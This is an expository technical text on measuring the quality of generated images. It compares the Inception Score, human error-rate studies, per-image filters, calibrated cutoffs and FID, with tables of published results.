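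The same researchers ran the test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Workers were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, and the paper calls the generated digits "completely indistinguishable" from real ones. Workers who were only guessing would score that far from 50% about 3% of the time, so they may have noticed a slight difference. The error rate was near 50% on digits but evidently not on photographs of animals and vehicles, even though the same team built both generators.

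### Judges differ more than models do

When Salimans and his co-authors sorted the CIFAR-10 images themselves, their error rate was under 5%, compared with 21.3% for the workers judging the same generator. That gap is more than twice as large as the effect of keeping only the top 1% of images. The paper suggests that the workers may not have known CIFAR-10 well enough or cared enough about the task. Showing workers their mistakes also made them stricter.

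A small study gives an idea of how much individual judgments vary. Soviany, Ardei and colleagues (2019), in *Image Difficulty Curriculum for Generative Adversarial Networks (CuGAN)*, tested whether a GAN learns better when easy photographs count for more early in training. They showed ten annotators the same 600 images in random order. The set contained 200 real CIFAR-10 photographs, 200 images from an existing GAN called SNGAN, and 200 from SNGAN trained with the new method. The table shows results for four of the annotators and the average for all ten.

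| Annotator | Real photographs called real | SNGAN images called real | New method's images called real | Error rate on all 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 195 | 111 | 123 | 40% |
| D | 168 | 18 | 27 | 13% |
| I | 95 | 24 | 28 | 26% |
| J | 127 | 11 | 23 | 18% |
| Average of ten | 148.5 | 36.8 | 50.0 | 23% |

Annotator B accepted ten times as many SNGAN images as annotator J. Much of this difference comes from leniency rather than eyesight. A third of all the images were real, but annotator B called 72% of the images real, while annotator I called only 25% real and rejected more than half of the genuine photographs.

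Yet all ten annotators accepted more images from the new method than from SNGAN, one of them by a single image. The Inception Score also favours the new method, by 8.44 to 8.22, although Soviany and colleagues took the SNGAN figure from an earlier paper, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. While the annotators agreed on which model was better, they differed so widely on how good each one was that their judgments are hard to use for calibrating a cutoff. If half of a model's images had to pass as real, annotator B would approve both models and the other nine would approve neither.

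People's judgments also depend on what they are asked, because a picture can follow a requested layout well and still look fake. Çağlar and Temizel (2026), in *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, had 88 people look at real and generated satellite images. In one task, people saw a real image with its land-cover map and chose between pictures that three generators had made from the map. They chose pictures from a version of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, most often (39% of the time). In another task, people rated single images for realism from 1 to 5, and the same model's images had the lowest average of nine sets, at 2.51.

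### Making the test repeatable

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tried to make human inspection more reliable with methods from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. They designed two tests, one with a time limit and one without.

The timed test starts with an exposure of 500 milliseconds. The exposure becomes 30 milliseconds shorter when the judge keeps answering correctly and 10 milliseconds longer after a mistake, within a range of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Patterned noise follows each image so that the judge can't study an afterimage. Each judge goes through three blocks of 150 images, and the result is the most common exposure time in each block, averaged over the blocks. People need more time to judge realistic images correctly, so a longer time indicates more realistic images.

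In the untimed test, each judge classifies 50 real and 50 generated images, and the result is the error rate. Thirty judges rated each model, all of whom had first qualified by correctly classifying at least 65% of both real and generated images. The test took ten minutes per judge and cost about $60 per model, compared with an hour and $360 for the timed test. Both tests ranked the face generators in the same order, so the researchers used only the untimed test on other kinds of image.

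| Images | Generator | Error rate | Viewing time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 64 by 64 pixels | StyleGAN, with truncation | 50.7% | 439 ms |
| CelebA, 64 by 64 pixels | Progressive GAN | 40.3% | 364 ms |
| CelebA, 64 by 64 pixels | BEGAN | 10.0% | about 100 ms |
| CelebA, 64 by 64 pixels | WGAN-GP | 3.8% | about 100 ms |
| FFHQ, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | StyleGAN, with truncation | 27.6% | 363 ms |
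| FFHQ, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | StyleGAN, no truncation | 19.0% | 241 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN, with truncation | 23.3% | |
| CIFAR-10 | Progressive GAN | 14.8% | |
| CIFAR-10 | BEGAN | 14.5% | |
| CIFAR-10 | WGAN-GP | 13.2% | |

On ImageNet, results depended heavily on the category. Without truncation, BigGAN's images of lemons had an error rate of 20.2%, while its images of baseball players had a rate of only 2.2%. A single error rate for all of ImageNet would not show such differences, and neither does a single Inception Score.

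On CIFAR-10, Progressive GAN has a higher published Inception Score than the best GAN of 2016 (8.80 against 8.09), but the judges' error rate was lower in the 2019 study than in the 2016 one (14.8% against 21.3%). The images are unlikely to have become less convincing. The 2019 judges had passed a qualifying round, which probably made them harder to fool, and the copy of Progressive GAN they saw may have been weaker than the published one. Error rates from different studies are therefore no easier to compare than Inception Scores from different code.

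In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 41 generators with the same procedure, adapted from the untimed test. They collected 207,000 judgements from 1,036 people. Each person saw images from only one generator, mixed with real ones, in 40 practice trials and 200 trials that counted. Participants knew that half the images were real, had no time limit, and saw the correct answer after every response. At least 25 people judged each generator.

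In preliminary experiments, Stein and colleagues found no significant difference between the error rates in the two halves of the test, although the feedback could have made people stricter as the test went on. People may have done most of their learning in the practice trials. The study was also cheap, with payments to participants of roughly £2,000 at the rates the paper gives.

| Dataset | Generators | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
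|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 8.8% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 11 | 15.3% | 33.0% |
| LSUN bedrooms | 8 | 14.2% | 38.7% |
| FFHQ | 9 | 8.8% | 29.9% |

No generator reached 50%. Diffusion models were the most convincing type on every dataset except FFHQ, where they did about as well as GANs.

### Agreement beyond CIFAR-10

Stein and colleagues also computed the Inception Score for their generators. They report that it does not correlate strongly with human error on any of the datasets more complex than CIFAR-10, which are ImageNet, bedrooms and faces.

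This is expected for bedrooms and faces, because the classifier's labels do not suit them. It is more surprising for ImageNet, where the labels fit. A likely reason is that an object can be recognisable even when the image does not look real. For example, a lemon can be easy to identify but have a texture that would not appear in a photograph.

The ImageNet test included only eleven generators, so a correlation had to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, and the study could have missed a moderate one. The researchers also used an adapted version of Barratt's code, which does not shuffle the images, so the scores would be wrong if the ImageNet pictures were in class order. These weaknesses don't show that the Inception Score works on ImageNet, but they make the evidence against it less secure there than on faces.

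The good result on CIFAR-10 also calls for some caution, because the generators there fall into two groups, five with error rates between 9% and 21% and eight between 34% and 44%. A metric can correlate strongly with human error just by separating the poor group from the good one, but that doesn't help a researcher choose between two good generators.

Other metrics that use the Inception network have similar trouble. In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) compared many metrics, though not the Inception Score, with the 2023 judgements. For every metric in the next table, perfect agreement would be −1, because a lower metric value should go with a higher human error rate.

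| Metric | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | LSUN bedrooms | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | −0.96 | 0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| Kernel distance, Inception features | −0.95 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 features | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| CMMD, CLIP features | −0.96 | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.20 |
| SAS | −0.77 | −0.69 | −0.96 | −0.90 |

The two distances based on Inception features match human judgments almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on bedrooms, and on ImageNet the correlation has the wrong sign. Alternative networks include DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabeled images, and CLIP, which learned to match images with text. Changing only the network greatly improves the Fréchet distance's agreement with human judgments on bedrooms and ImageNet. This suggests that part of the Inception Score's problem lies in its network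 and would remain with a better formula.

Ristori and colleagues propose the SAS metric. They train a new classifier for each generator to tell its images from real ones, then combine the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels affect its decision. SAS is the only metric in the table with a significant correlation on all four datasets. But the researchers compared eight ways of summarising the pixel values on these same judgements, and the one they use did best overall, so new generators and new judges would provide a fairer test.

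In the satellite study, the Stable Diffusion set that people rated least realistic had by far the highest Inception Score, 6.19, while the real images that people rated most realistic scored 3.79. Across the eight sets with both an Inception Score and a realism rating, the correlation between the two is about −0.5. Without that Stable Diffusion set, it is about +0.2. Eight sets are too few for either correlation to be reliable, but neither shows the strong positive relation that a measure of realism should have.

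Çağlar and Temizel also altered the images and asked people whether the original and altered versions showed the same scene. When they cropped, flipped, distorted and rotated the images and added noise, all at once, people's accuracy fell from 97% to 57%, not far above guessing. The same treatment raised the Inception Score of the real test images from 3.79 to 4.74. People were judging whether they recognised the scene, not whether it looked realistic, but the 25% rise in the score seems unlikely to reflect better images.

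Truncation can roughly double BigGAN's Inception Score on ImageNet, but the judges in the *HYPE* tests saw no benefit from it on five ImageNet categories. Their average error rate was 13.0% with truncation and 14.4% without, and the researchers could not reliably separate the two versions. The researchers did not compute Inception Scores for these images, and they used only one level of truncation.

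### What a rate of 50% means

The great advantage of the human error rate is that 50% means basically the same thing for every dataset, namely that the judges could not tell generated images from real ones. The Inception Score has no equivalent value, since generated images can score higher than real photographs.

But how impressive a 50% rate is depends on the real images in the comparison. On CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels, judges called 62% of StyleGAN's faces real, and about 61% of the real faces. On FFHQ at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the same kind of generator reached a rate of only 27.6%. Real photographs at thumbnail size have lost most of the detail that would help judges distinguish them from generated faces.

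Careless judges also push the error rate towards 50%. Suppose attentive judges are wrong about 20% of the images, and a fifth of the judges click at random. The overall error rate is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%, which makes the generator look better than it is. Screening, practice and payment for correct answers can all limit this.

Judges also adjust their standards to the images they see. In the 2023 study, the real CIFAR-10 photographs came from the same pool of 2,000 for every generator. People called 9% of these photographs fake when the generated images came from the weakest generator, and 42% when the generated images came from PFGM++, one of the strongest. A high error rate therefore means both that generated images pass as real and that people doubt real ones.

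People can judge a single image, which the Inception Score cannot do, but a reliable verdict on one image takes several judges. With 25 people each seeing 100 generated images from a pool of 2,000, each image gets 1.25 views on average, which is enough to rate the generator but far too few to rate individual images. Judges can also easily miss rare failures. If one image in 1,000 is badly broken, a judge who sees 100 images has only about a 10% chance of seeing a broken one.

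### Missing variety and copied photographs

A judge who sees images one at a time is unlikely to notice what a generator leaves out. The judge might spot a recurring face, especially with feedback after every answer, but a moderate loss of variety is much harder to see.

Stein and colleagues included the diffusion model DiT-XL-2 twice, once with weak guidance and once with strong. Strong guidance raised its human error rate from 28.6% to 33.0%, the highest of any ImageNet generator, but it also reduced the variety within each category. The effective number of different images per category, measured by the Vendi Score on DINOv2 features, fell from 14.2 to 5.6, compared with 15.9 for real photographs. Judged by the human error rate alone, the less varied version is better. The Inception Score would probably favour it too, as it did the strongly guided images of Ho and Salimans, but that agreement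 would only show that neither measure detects the loss of variety.

People might also mistake unusual images for fakes, which would penalise generators with more variety. The 2023 study checked this by comparing how unusual each real photograph was with how often people judged it fake. It found no correlation on ImageNet or FFHQ. The small correlations on CIFAR-10 and LSUN bedrooms came mostly from poor-quality images and computer renderings among the supposedly real photographs, which people had some reason to reject.

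Copying training images can improve a generator's result, because each copy that a judge accepts as real raises the generator's error rate. Most of the CIFAR-10 generators in the 2023 study produced some near-exact copies, and the more complex models tended to produce more of them. To find the copies, the researchers measured the pixel distance from each generated image to its closest training image, then divided it by that training image's average distance to its own nearest neighbours. A very low ratio suggests a copy, but the researchers had to tune the threshold by hand.

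## Choosing a cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable images

People can use a cutoff to decide whether a generator is good enough to use, or whether a single image is good enough to keep. The Inception Score can only help with the first decision, because it gives one number for a whole set of images. To sort individual images, people use other measures, each with its own cutoff.

### Two hundred GANs and seventeen cutoffs

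In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) wanted to show that their method, WGAN-GP, could train networks that ordinary GAN training fails to train. In WGAN-GP, the discriminator gives each image a score instead of a probability of being real, and a penalty applies when the score changes too steeply as the image changes.

The researchers drew 200 network designs at random from a family of 9,216 that varied in depth, width and a few other settings. They trained each design twice on 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet photographs, once as a standard GAN and once with WGAN-GP, and counted a run as a success if its Inception Score exceeded a minimum. They reported results for 17 minimums between 1.0 and 9.0, and the table shows seven.

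| Cutoff | Standard GAN successes (of 200) | WGAN-GP successes (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 192 | 200 |
| 3.0 | 111 | 198 |
| 5.0 | 42 | 189 |
| 6.0 | 21 | 166 |
| 7.0 | 6 | 109 |
| 8.0 | 1 | 34 |
| 9.0 | 0 | 0 |

At a cutoff of 1.0, the two methods look almost equally reliable. At 5.0 WGAN-GP succeeds four and a half times as often, at 8.0 it succeeds 34 times as often, and at 9.0 both fail completely. A researcher who picked one cutoff after seeing the results could have supported any of these conclusions. The results for all 17 cutoffs show that WGAN-GP is ahead at every cutoff below 9.0, so its lead doesn't depend on choosing a particular one.

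The median standard GAN scored between 3.0 and 3.5, and the median WGAN-GP between 7.0 and 7.5. Many WGAN-GP runs are therefore close to 7, and raising the cutoff from 7.0 to 7.5 turns 39 of the 109 successes into failures. Using another version of the classifier can change scores on CIFAR-10 by 1.5. If it lowered them by that much, a cutoff of 7.0 would have the same effect as 8.5 does now, and WGAN-GP would have 6 successes instead of 109.

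Reaching 7.0 also doesn't mean the images are acceptable. Gulrajani and colleagues report a score of 7.24 for their standard DCGAN, so a cutoff of 7.0 roughly tests whether a design trained as well as a familiar baseline. Real ImageNet photographs score 59.1 at 64 by 64 pixels, and probably still score well above 9 at 32 by 32. When Gulrajani and colleagues compared training methods on LSUN bedrooms, they printed sample images for readers to inspect and set no minimum score.

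Chance can also decide whether a model close to the cutoff passes. The BigGAN that Chong and Forsyth scored repeatedly on CIFAR-10 averaged 8.44, and it would pass a cutoff of 8.5 about three times in ten if its scores follow a bell curve. Someone who tried ten times and reported the best result would pass 97% of the time. A rule for accepting models therefore has to specify the number of images and the number of attempts.

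### Moving a cutoff of 7.0 to other datasets

Suppose someone has settled on a cutoff of 7.0 for CIFAR-10, where real photographs score 11.24, and wants an equivalent for CelebA, where they score 3.29. An unchanged cutoff of 7.0 would fail the real faces. There are three obvious ways to rescale it:

- **Share of the real-image score.** On CIFAR-10, 7.0 is 62.3% of 11.24, and the same share of 3.29 is 2.05.
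- **Share of the distance above 1, the lowest possible score.** On CIFAR-10 this is 6.0 / 10.24, or 58.6%. On CelebA the same share gives 1 + 0.586 × 2.29 = 2.34.
- **Share of the logarithm.** On CIFAR-10 this is ln 7.0 / ln 11.24, or 80.4%. On CelebA the cutoff becomes e^(0.804 × ln 3.29) = 2.61.

The logarithm is the best justified in theory, because it is the mean divergence used to calculate the score and is zero at the lowest possible score. But the formula doesn't imply that 80% of the real images' divergence means the same quality on two datasets. The next table applies all three rules to two more datasets.

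| Rule | CelebA (real images 3.29) | LSUN bedrooms (2.36) | ImageNet, 256 by 256 pixels (234) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Share of the real-image score | 2.05 | 1.47 | 146 |
| Share of the distance above 1 | 2.34 | 1.80 | 138 |
| Share of the logarithm | 2.61 | 1.99 | 80 |

On ImageNet, a generator that scores 100 would pass under one rule and fail under the other two.

The CelebA cutoffs can be tested on the generated faces in *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces*. Cutoffs of 2.05 and 2.34 accept the set of severely broken faces, which scores 2.58, and reject the set with almost no broken faces, which scores 1.62. A cutoff of 2.61 rejects every set of generated faces in the paper, including these two.

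Even that rejection is fragile, because the broken faces score only 0.03 below the cutoff. Using another published score for real CIFAR-10 photographs, 11.95 instead of 11.24, lowers the cutoff to 2.55, and the broken faces pass. Using the other published score for real CelebA faces, 3.76 instead of 3.29, raises the cutoff to 2.90.

Any cutoff low enough to accept a score of 1.62 also accepts 2.58, so a better formula for choosing the cutoff wouldn't help. Rescaling can adjust a cutoff to the range of scores on a dataset, but it only works if better images already score higher on that dataset.

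### Measures for a single image

Unlike an image's contribution to the Inception Score, the entropy of its label distribution does not depend on the other images in the set. With Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, an entropy cutoff of 0.05 (about 99% of the probability on one class) would accept 99.6% of the real training images. Images from three of their GANs had mean entropies between 0.079 and 0.124, so at least some images from each GAN would fail.

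The 99.6% is probably too high, since the classifier was trained on the same photographs. Rosca and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier probably had a mean entropy of about 0.09 on real test images, although a few photographs with very high entropy could account for most of that. A cutoff should therefore be based on photographs that the classifier was not trained on.

With the ImageNet classifier, a single entropy cutoff is stricter for some classes than others. A cutoff of 3 would accept a typical CIFAR-10 truck but reject a typical bird. Low entropy is also evidence only that an image is easy to label. Barratt and Sharma's adjusted noise would pass almost any cutoff.

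The realism score, which Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, introduced, compares each generated image with real photographs. A network turns every image into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar images have similar features. Around each real photograph, the method draws a sphere in this space that reaches as far as its third-nearest real neighbour. The realism score R of a generated image g is then

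R = the largest value, over all real photographs r, of (radius of r's sphere) / (distance from g to r).

For example, if a real photograph's sphere has a radius of 10, a generated image at a distance of 8 from the photograph scores 10/8 = 1.25 against it, and one at a distance of 12.5 scores 0.8. An image with an R of at least 1 lies inside at least one sphere, so it is as close to some real photograph as that photograph's near neighbours are. This makes 1 a natural cutoff.

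Unusual photographs have few close neighbours, so their spheres are very large. A generated image can land in one of these spheres and get a very inaccurate score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore ignore the larger half of the spheres. This makes the scores more consistent, but a good image of an unusual subject can now score below 1. The cutoff also depends on the choice of the third neighbour, since using the fifth would enlarge the spheres and let more images pass.

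The researchers loosened the cutoff in one experiment. They took 500,000 pairs of generated faces, all with an R of at least 1, and had the generator produce a gradual transition between the faces in each pair. They thought it unrealistic to expect every intermediate face to reach 1, so they counted a transition as bad only if more than a quarter of its images had an R below 0.9. Under this rule, 2.4% of the transitions were bad.

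The evidence that R matches what people see comes from examples at the extremes. Among 1,000 BigGAN images, those with the highest scores generally showed a clear object, while those with the lowest often showed one distorted beyond recognition. These examples don't establish which score people would choose as the cutoff. Low-scoring faces also often had hats, microphones or varied backgrounds, so a strict cutoff would remove some variety along with the flawed images.

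A high R can also be a warning. *Rarity Score* (2022) points out that R can be large even for a photograph with a small sphere, if the generated image is very close to the photograph. An exact copy of a photograph is at a distance of zero, so its R is infinite, and a filter that keeps every image with an R above 1 would keep it.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often filter generated images with a network that performs the task the images are meant to train. *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection* (2026) describes a program that adds litter to underwater photographs to create training images for a litter detector. The program runs an existing detector, trained on real photographs, on each image and discards the image if the detector's confidence in the added object is below 0.5. This removed 11% to 25% of the images, with higher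 rates in murkier water.

The researchers preferred this rule to manual inspection because it is repeatable. But a confidence of 0.5 has no known relation to what a person would accept. The detector may also assign low confidence to real litter in murky water. If so, the filter removes realistic but difficult images, which may be the most useful for training a new detector.

*Synthetic-Child* (2026) describes a program that generates pictures of children in specified postures and a second network that estimates where the joints are. The researchers used 200 validation images to choose two cutoffs, a minimum confidence of 0.5 and a maximum displacement of 0.15. All their checks together removed about 100 images, less than 1%, and left 11,900. That rate is far below the 11% to 25% for underwater litter, but without labelled images nobody can tell whether the pictures were better or the filter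 was looser.

*UniDG* (2026), a method that generates images of defects, used human judgments to check a cutoff. People judged 500 captions written by a model, and the captions were more often accurate when the model's confidence score was higher. This supported a minimum confidence of 0.8. *UniDG* also tested four cutoffs for a second model's rating of each example. Values below 4.0 kept too many borderline examples and 4.4 discarded too many, so the method uses 4.2, which discards about 30%.

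*PixVerve* (2026) filters images of 100 million pixels, which are too large for a model to examine closely at once. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, inspects ten patches of each image, six with the most texture and four chosen at random. The filter drops the image if more than one patch has visible flaws. Allowing one flagged patch protects good images from the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of clean patches, independently of each other, this rule would reject 9% of flawless images, while allowing no flags would reject 40%. But the ten patches cover only about 6% of the image, so the filter needs its separate check of important objects to catch a flaw like a single deformed hand.

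A cutoff by rank doesn't require choosing an absolute threshold. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) excludes the generated medical images that rank in the lowest quarter. This rule works on any dataset, but it removes a quarter of the images however good they are. If half the images were bad and the ranking were perfect, a third of the remaining images would still be bad.

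*BlendFusion* (2026) describes a filter with two cutoffs, one on CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture fits its caption, and one on a prediction of how attractive people would find the picture. Using both makes sense because choosing images by one measure can lower the other. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated many candidates for each caption and kept the one that scored best on a chosen measure. Choosing by attractiveness raised the average attractiveness rating from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Choosing by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore to 0.82 but lowered attractiveness to 5.68.

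Ma and colleagues also generated ImageNet pictures and kept those to which the Inception classifier gave the highest probability for the requested category. The Inception Score rose substantially as the number of candidates grew. It also rose when they selected with two other classifiers, but the images became much less varied, and with enough candidates the set showed mode collapse. They call this "verifier hacking". A generator that fails an Inception Score cutoff could therefore pass it after someone filters its images, even if the filtered set has lost much of its variety.

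Stricter filtering of training images can also harm the generator. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares two versions of an image generator, one trained on a more heavily filtered collection. That version's images were further from real images at all 32 points measured. Its score for writing legible text inside pictures fell from 0.52 to 0.12, possibly because the filter had removed many pictures containing text.

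### How to set a defensible cutoff

The cutoff depends first on what the images are for. A company that prints generated pictures on products may lose customers over a single deformed hand. Someone who trains a classifier on generated images can tolerate some deformed hands but needs the filter to keep some unusual poses.

People then have to label a sample of images as acceptable or unacceptable for that purpose. Several people should judge each image, because individual standards differ widely. With these labels, one can count the false acceptances (unacceptable images that pass) and false rejections (acceptable images that fail) at each possible cutoff. Plotting one count against the other shows the tradeoff between them.

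Suppose people judge 800 of 1,000 generated images acceptable and 200 unacceptable. The table gives invented results for three cutoffs on an image-level measure, with the total cost under two assumptions.

| Cutoff | False acceptances (of 200) | False rejections (of 800) | Cost if both mistakes cost 1 | Cost if a false acceptance costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 120 | 16 | 136 | 1,216 |
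| Medium | 40 | 120 | 160 | 520 |
| Strict | 6 | 360 | 366 | 420 |

The loose cutoff does the least overall harm if accepting an unacceptable image is as serious as rejecting an acceptable one, but the strict cutoff is better if it is ten times as serious. The measure and the labels are the same in both cases, so the best cutoff differs only because the intended use determines how serious each mistake is.

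The sample also has to be large enough to detect the failure rate that matters. If people find no unacceptable images among 300 that passed the cutoff, the true share could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 unacceptable images in a product with a million.

#### Calibrating a cheap measure against a trusted one

Wu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering with Confidence*, propose a formal way to choose the cutoff when a trusted measure, such as human judgement, is too expensive to apply to every image. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

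1. A generator makes several new versions of each of, say, 100 photographs.
2. Both the trusted measure and the cheap one rate every version.
3. For each photograph, a program finds the lowest cutoff on the cheap measure that lets through no more than an allowed number of bad versions.
4. The program sorts these 100 cutoffs and picks the 91st smallest.

For a new photograph from the same source, there is then at least a 90% chance that no more than the allowed number of bad versions will pass. This guarantee covers only false acceptances. A cutoff that rejected every image would satisfy it, so false rejections must be counted separately.

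One cutoff for all photographs can also be too crude. Wu and colleagues tested their method on about 173 photographs of arctic foxes and toucans. An image generator repainted 70% of each photograph, and the researchers added deliberately bad images for the filter to remove. They then trained a classifier on the photographs and the images that passed the filter.

| Training images | Accuracy on new photographs |
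|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 78.6% |
| With all generated images | 80.2% |
| With a fixed, uncalibrated cutoff | 80.4% |
| With one calibrated cutoff | 76.3% |
| With a calibrated cutoff for each photograph | 82.3% |

The single calibrated cutoff did worse than no filter, while adjusting the cutoff to each photograph worked best. The differences are small given that they come from averages of five runs, with standard deviations as high as 5.5 points. The trusted measure was also CLIP's score for each image, so the experiment shows little about agreement with human judgment.

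#### Real images as a control

Real images should be tested the same way, since a cutoff that rejects many of them is probably measuring something other than realism. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used several vision-language models to judge whether photographs of bad weather looked real. The models accepted 99.2% of real fog images but only 93.3% of real rain images and 91.7% of real snow images. If the required acceptance rate had been 95%, real rain and snow would have failed. Two generators that added snow to clear scenes reached 92.5%, slightly above real snow, but the difference means little with only 40 real images per condition.

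The automatic quality check in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues, 2026) passed 53.1% of one set of generated chest X-rays and 74.7% of real ones. It passed 83.1% of the real X-rays taken in the standard position, from back to front, but only 47.5% of those taken from front to back with portable equipment, often at the bedside. A hospital that used this check to clean its data would lose a disproportionate number of bedside images.

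#### New data and new generators

Shahriyar and colleagues also show that a cutoff set on one dataset can fail on another. They built a second check that estimates whether an X-ray is generated, and used 3,000 real images from one collection to choose a cutoff that should mistakenly flag 5% of real images. It flagged 4.8% of new real images from that collection, but 59.4% of real images from another.

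Ordinary image compression made the cutoff unreliable even within the first collection. After the researchers saved the images as JPEGs, the check wrongly flagged 82% of the real ones. Choosing a new cutoff on compressed images reduced this to 6.5%, but the share of generated X-rays that the check caught fell from 98.7% to 48.6%, because a new cutoff can't recover information that compression has removed. Similarly, anyone who sets a cutoff for the Inception Score has to keep the same copy of the classifier, image size, enlargement method and number of images.

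The cutoff then needs another test on generators that were not used to set it. The X-ray check, trained on images from one generator, caught all 1,000 test images from that generator but missed 6.5% of those from a second generator. A version trained on images from the second generator missed 11.4% of those from the first.

People may also start choosing images that will pass. When another model picked the 20 best-looking X-rays from 1,000 generated ones, 17 passed the quality check, compared with 8 of 20 picked at random. That model had no access to the check's verdicts or criteria. Having people label new samples from time to time would show whether the images that pass are still acceptable.

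#### Too few generators for a model-level cutoff

Setting a cutoff on the Inception Score itself is harder, because each generator provides only one data point. Even Stein and colleagues' large study has only 13 generators for CIFAR-10, and none has a human error rate between 21% and 34%. Suppose the standard were an error rate of 30%, and the score perfectly separated the generators below that gap from those above it. Any cutoff between the two groups' scores would then fit equally well, and the data would not determine which one corresponds to an error rate of 30%.

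### Comparing related models under one protocol

The best defence of the Inception Score is that Salimans and colleagues proposed it for comparing models, not for setting a cutoff. When the dataset, the code and the number of images stay the same, many of the score's faults affect every model similarly. For example, the ImageNet classifier makes low-confidence predictions for bird images from any GAN, so this effect mostly cancels when GANs are compared.

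Gulrajani and colleagues used the score in this way on CIFAR-10 to compare their penalty with weight clipping, an older technique that keeps the discriminator's parameters within fixed limits. In one comparison, both versions used the same optimiser and learning rate, and the version with the penalty improved faster and reached a higher score. This is good evidence for the penalty regardless of what a score of 6 or 7 means in absolute terms.

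The ranking of models can also hold on another dataset even when a cutoff does not. Zhou and colleagues trained four GANs on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, using 32-by-32-pixel images for both.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Modified AC-GAN | 7.41 | 7.28 |
| Modified AC-GAN with an extra training loss | 8.56 | 10.25 |
| LabelGAN | 8.63 | 10.82 |
| AM-GAN | 8.83 | 11.45 |

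The four models rank in the same order on both datasets, but with a cutoff of 9, all four would fail on CIFAR-10 and three would pass on Tiny ImageNet. The gap of 0.07 between the two middle models on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much, and they swapped places there when the researchers fixed each image's class in advance.

Small differences in score are hard to interpret even when many models are compared. In another experiment, Gulrajani and colleagues trained 174 designs with two versions of their penalty and counted how often each version scored higher. The counts were 100 and 77 (the paper does not explain why they total more than 174). They concluded that the difference was not statistically significant and called the metric "somewhat arbitrary".

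A fixed protocol also can't correct for a flaw in the score that affects the models differently. Jung scored all his generated faces with the same code and at the same size, and the broken ones still scored highest. Truncation and guidance cause a similar problem on ImageNet because they raise the score but reduce variety. Comparisons are most reliable between models of a similar kind, with the same truncation or guidance, on a dataset whose objects are among the classifier's classes. Even then, a large change in the score is a reason to look at the images, and a small change can't be interpreted without several training runs.

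A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model makes good images. In Salimans and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the researchers rarely mistook images from the top-ranked GAN for real ones.

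## Whether later metrics provide an absolute scale

A general quality threshold requires a metric whose values indicate the same quality on every dataset, and a cutoff that separates acceptable images from unacceptable ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the most widely used successor to the Inception Score, comes closer to meeting these requirements because it compares generated images with real ones.

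### What FID repairs

FID uses the Inception network's output one layer before the labels, where 2,048 features describe each image. A program computes the mean of each feature and the covariances between features, first for the real images and then for the generated ones. The distance is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr[Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)],

where μ is the list of means, Σ is the table of covariances, and r and g stand for real and generated. Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal.

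With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images. A generator with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 has an FID of 1 + 1 = 2. A generator that repeats one typical image has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, so its FID is 0 + 4 = 4. FID can therefore detect repetition within a label, which the Inception Score misses. FID also rose steadily with every kind of damage in Heusel and colleagues' tests on faces.

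On every dataset, an FID of zero means that the generated features have the same means and covariances as the real ones, but very different sets of images can share both. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until their features roughly matched the means and covariances of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs. According to *MIND* (2026), which proposes a replacement metric, FID can also fall without any visible change in the images.

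Real photographs score as high as 58.6 because FID, like the Inception Score, is biased in small samples. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) warns that the bias can affect comparisons between models even at practical sample sizes. The bias is much smaller with 50,000 images, but real ImageNet validation photographs still have an FID of 1.68 from the training set.

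### One model on several datasets

Mimicry, a software library for training GANs, publishes FIDs for the same models on several datasets. The table shows two of the models in Mimicry's *Baselines*.

| Dataset | Image size (pixels) | SNGAN | SSGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 64 × 64 | 5.71 | 6.03 |
| CelebA | 128 × 128 | 12.93 | 15.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 16.77 | 14.65 |
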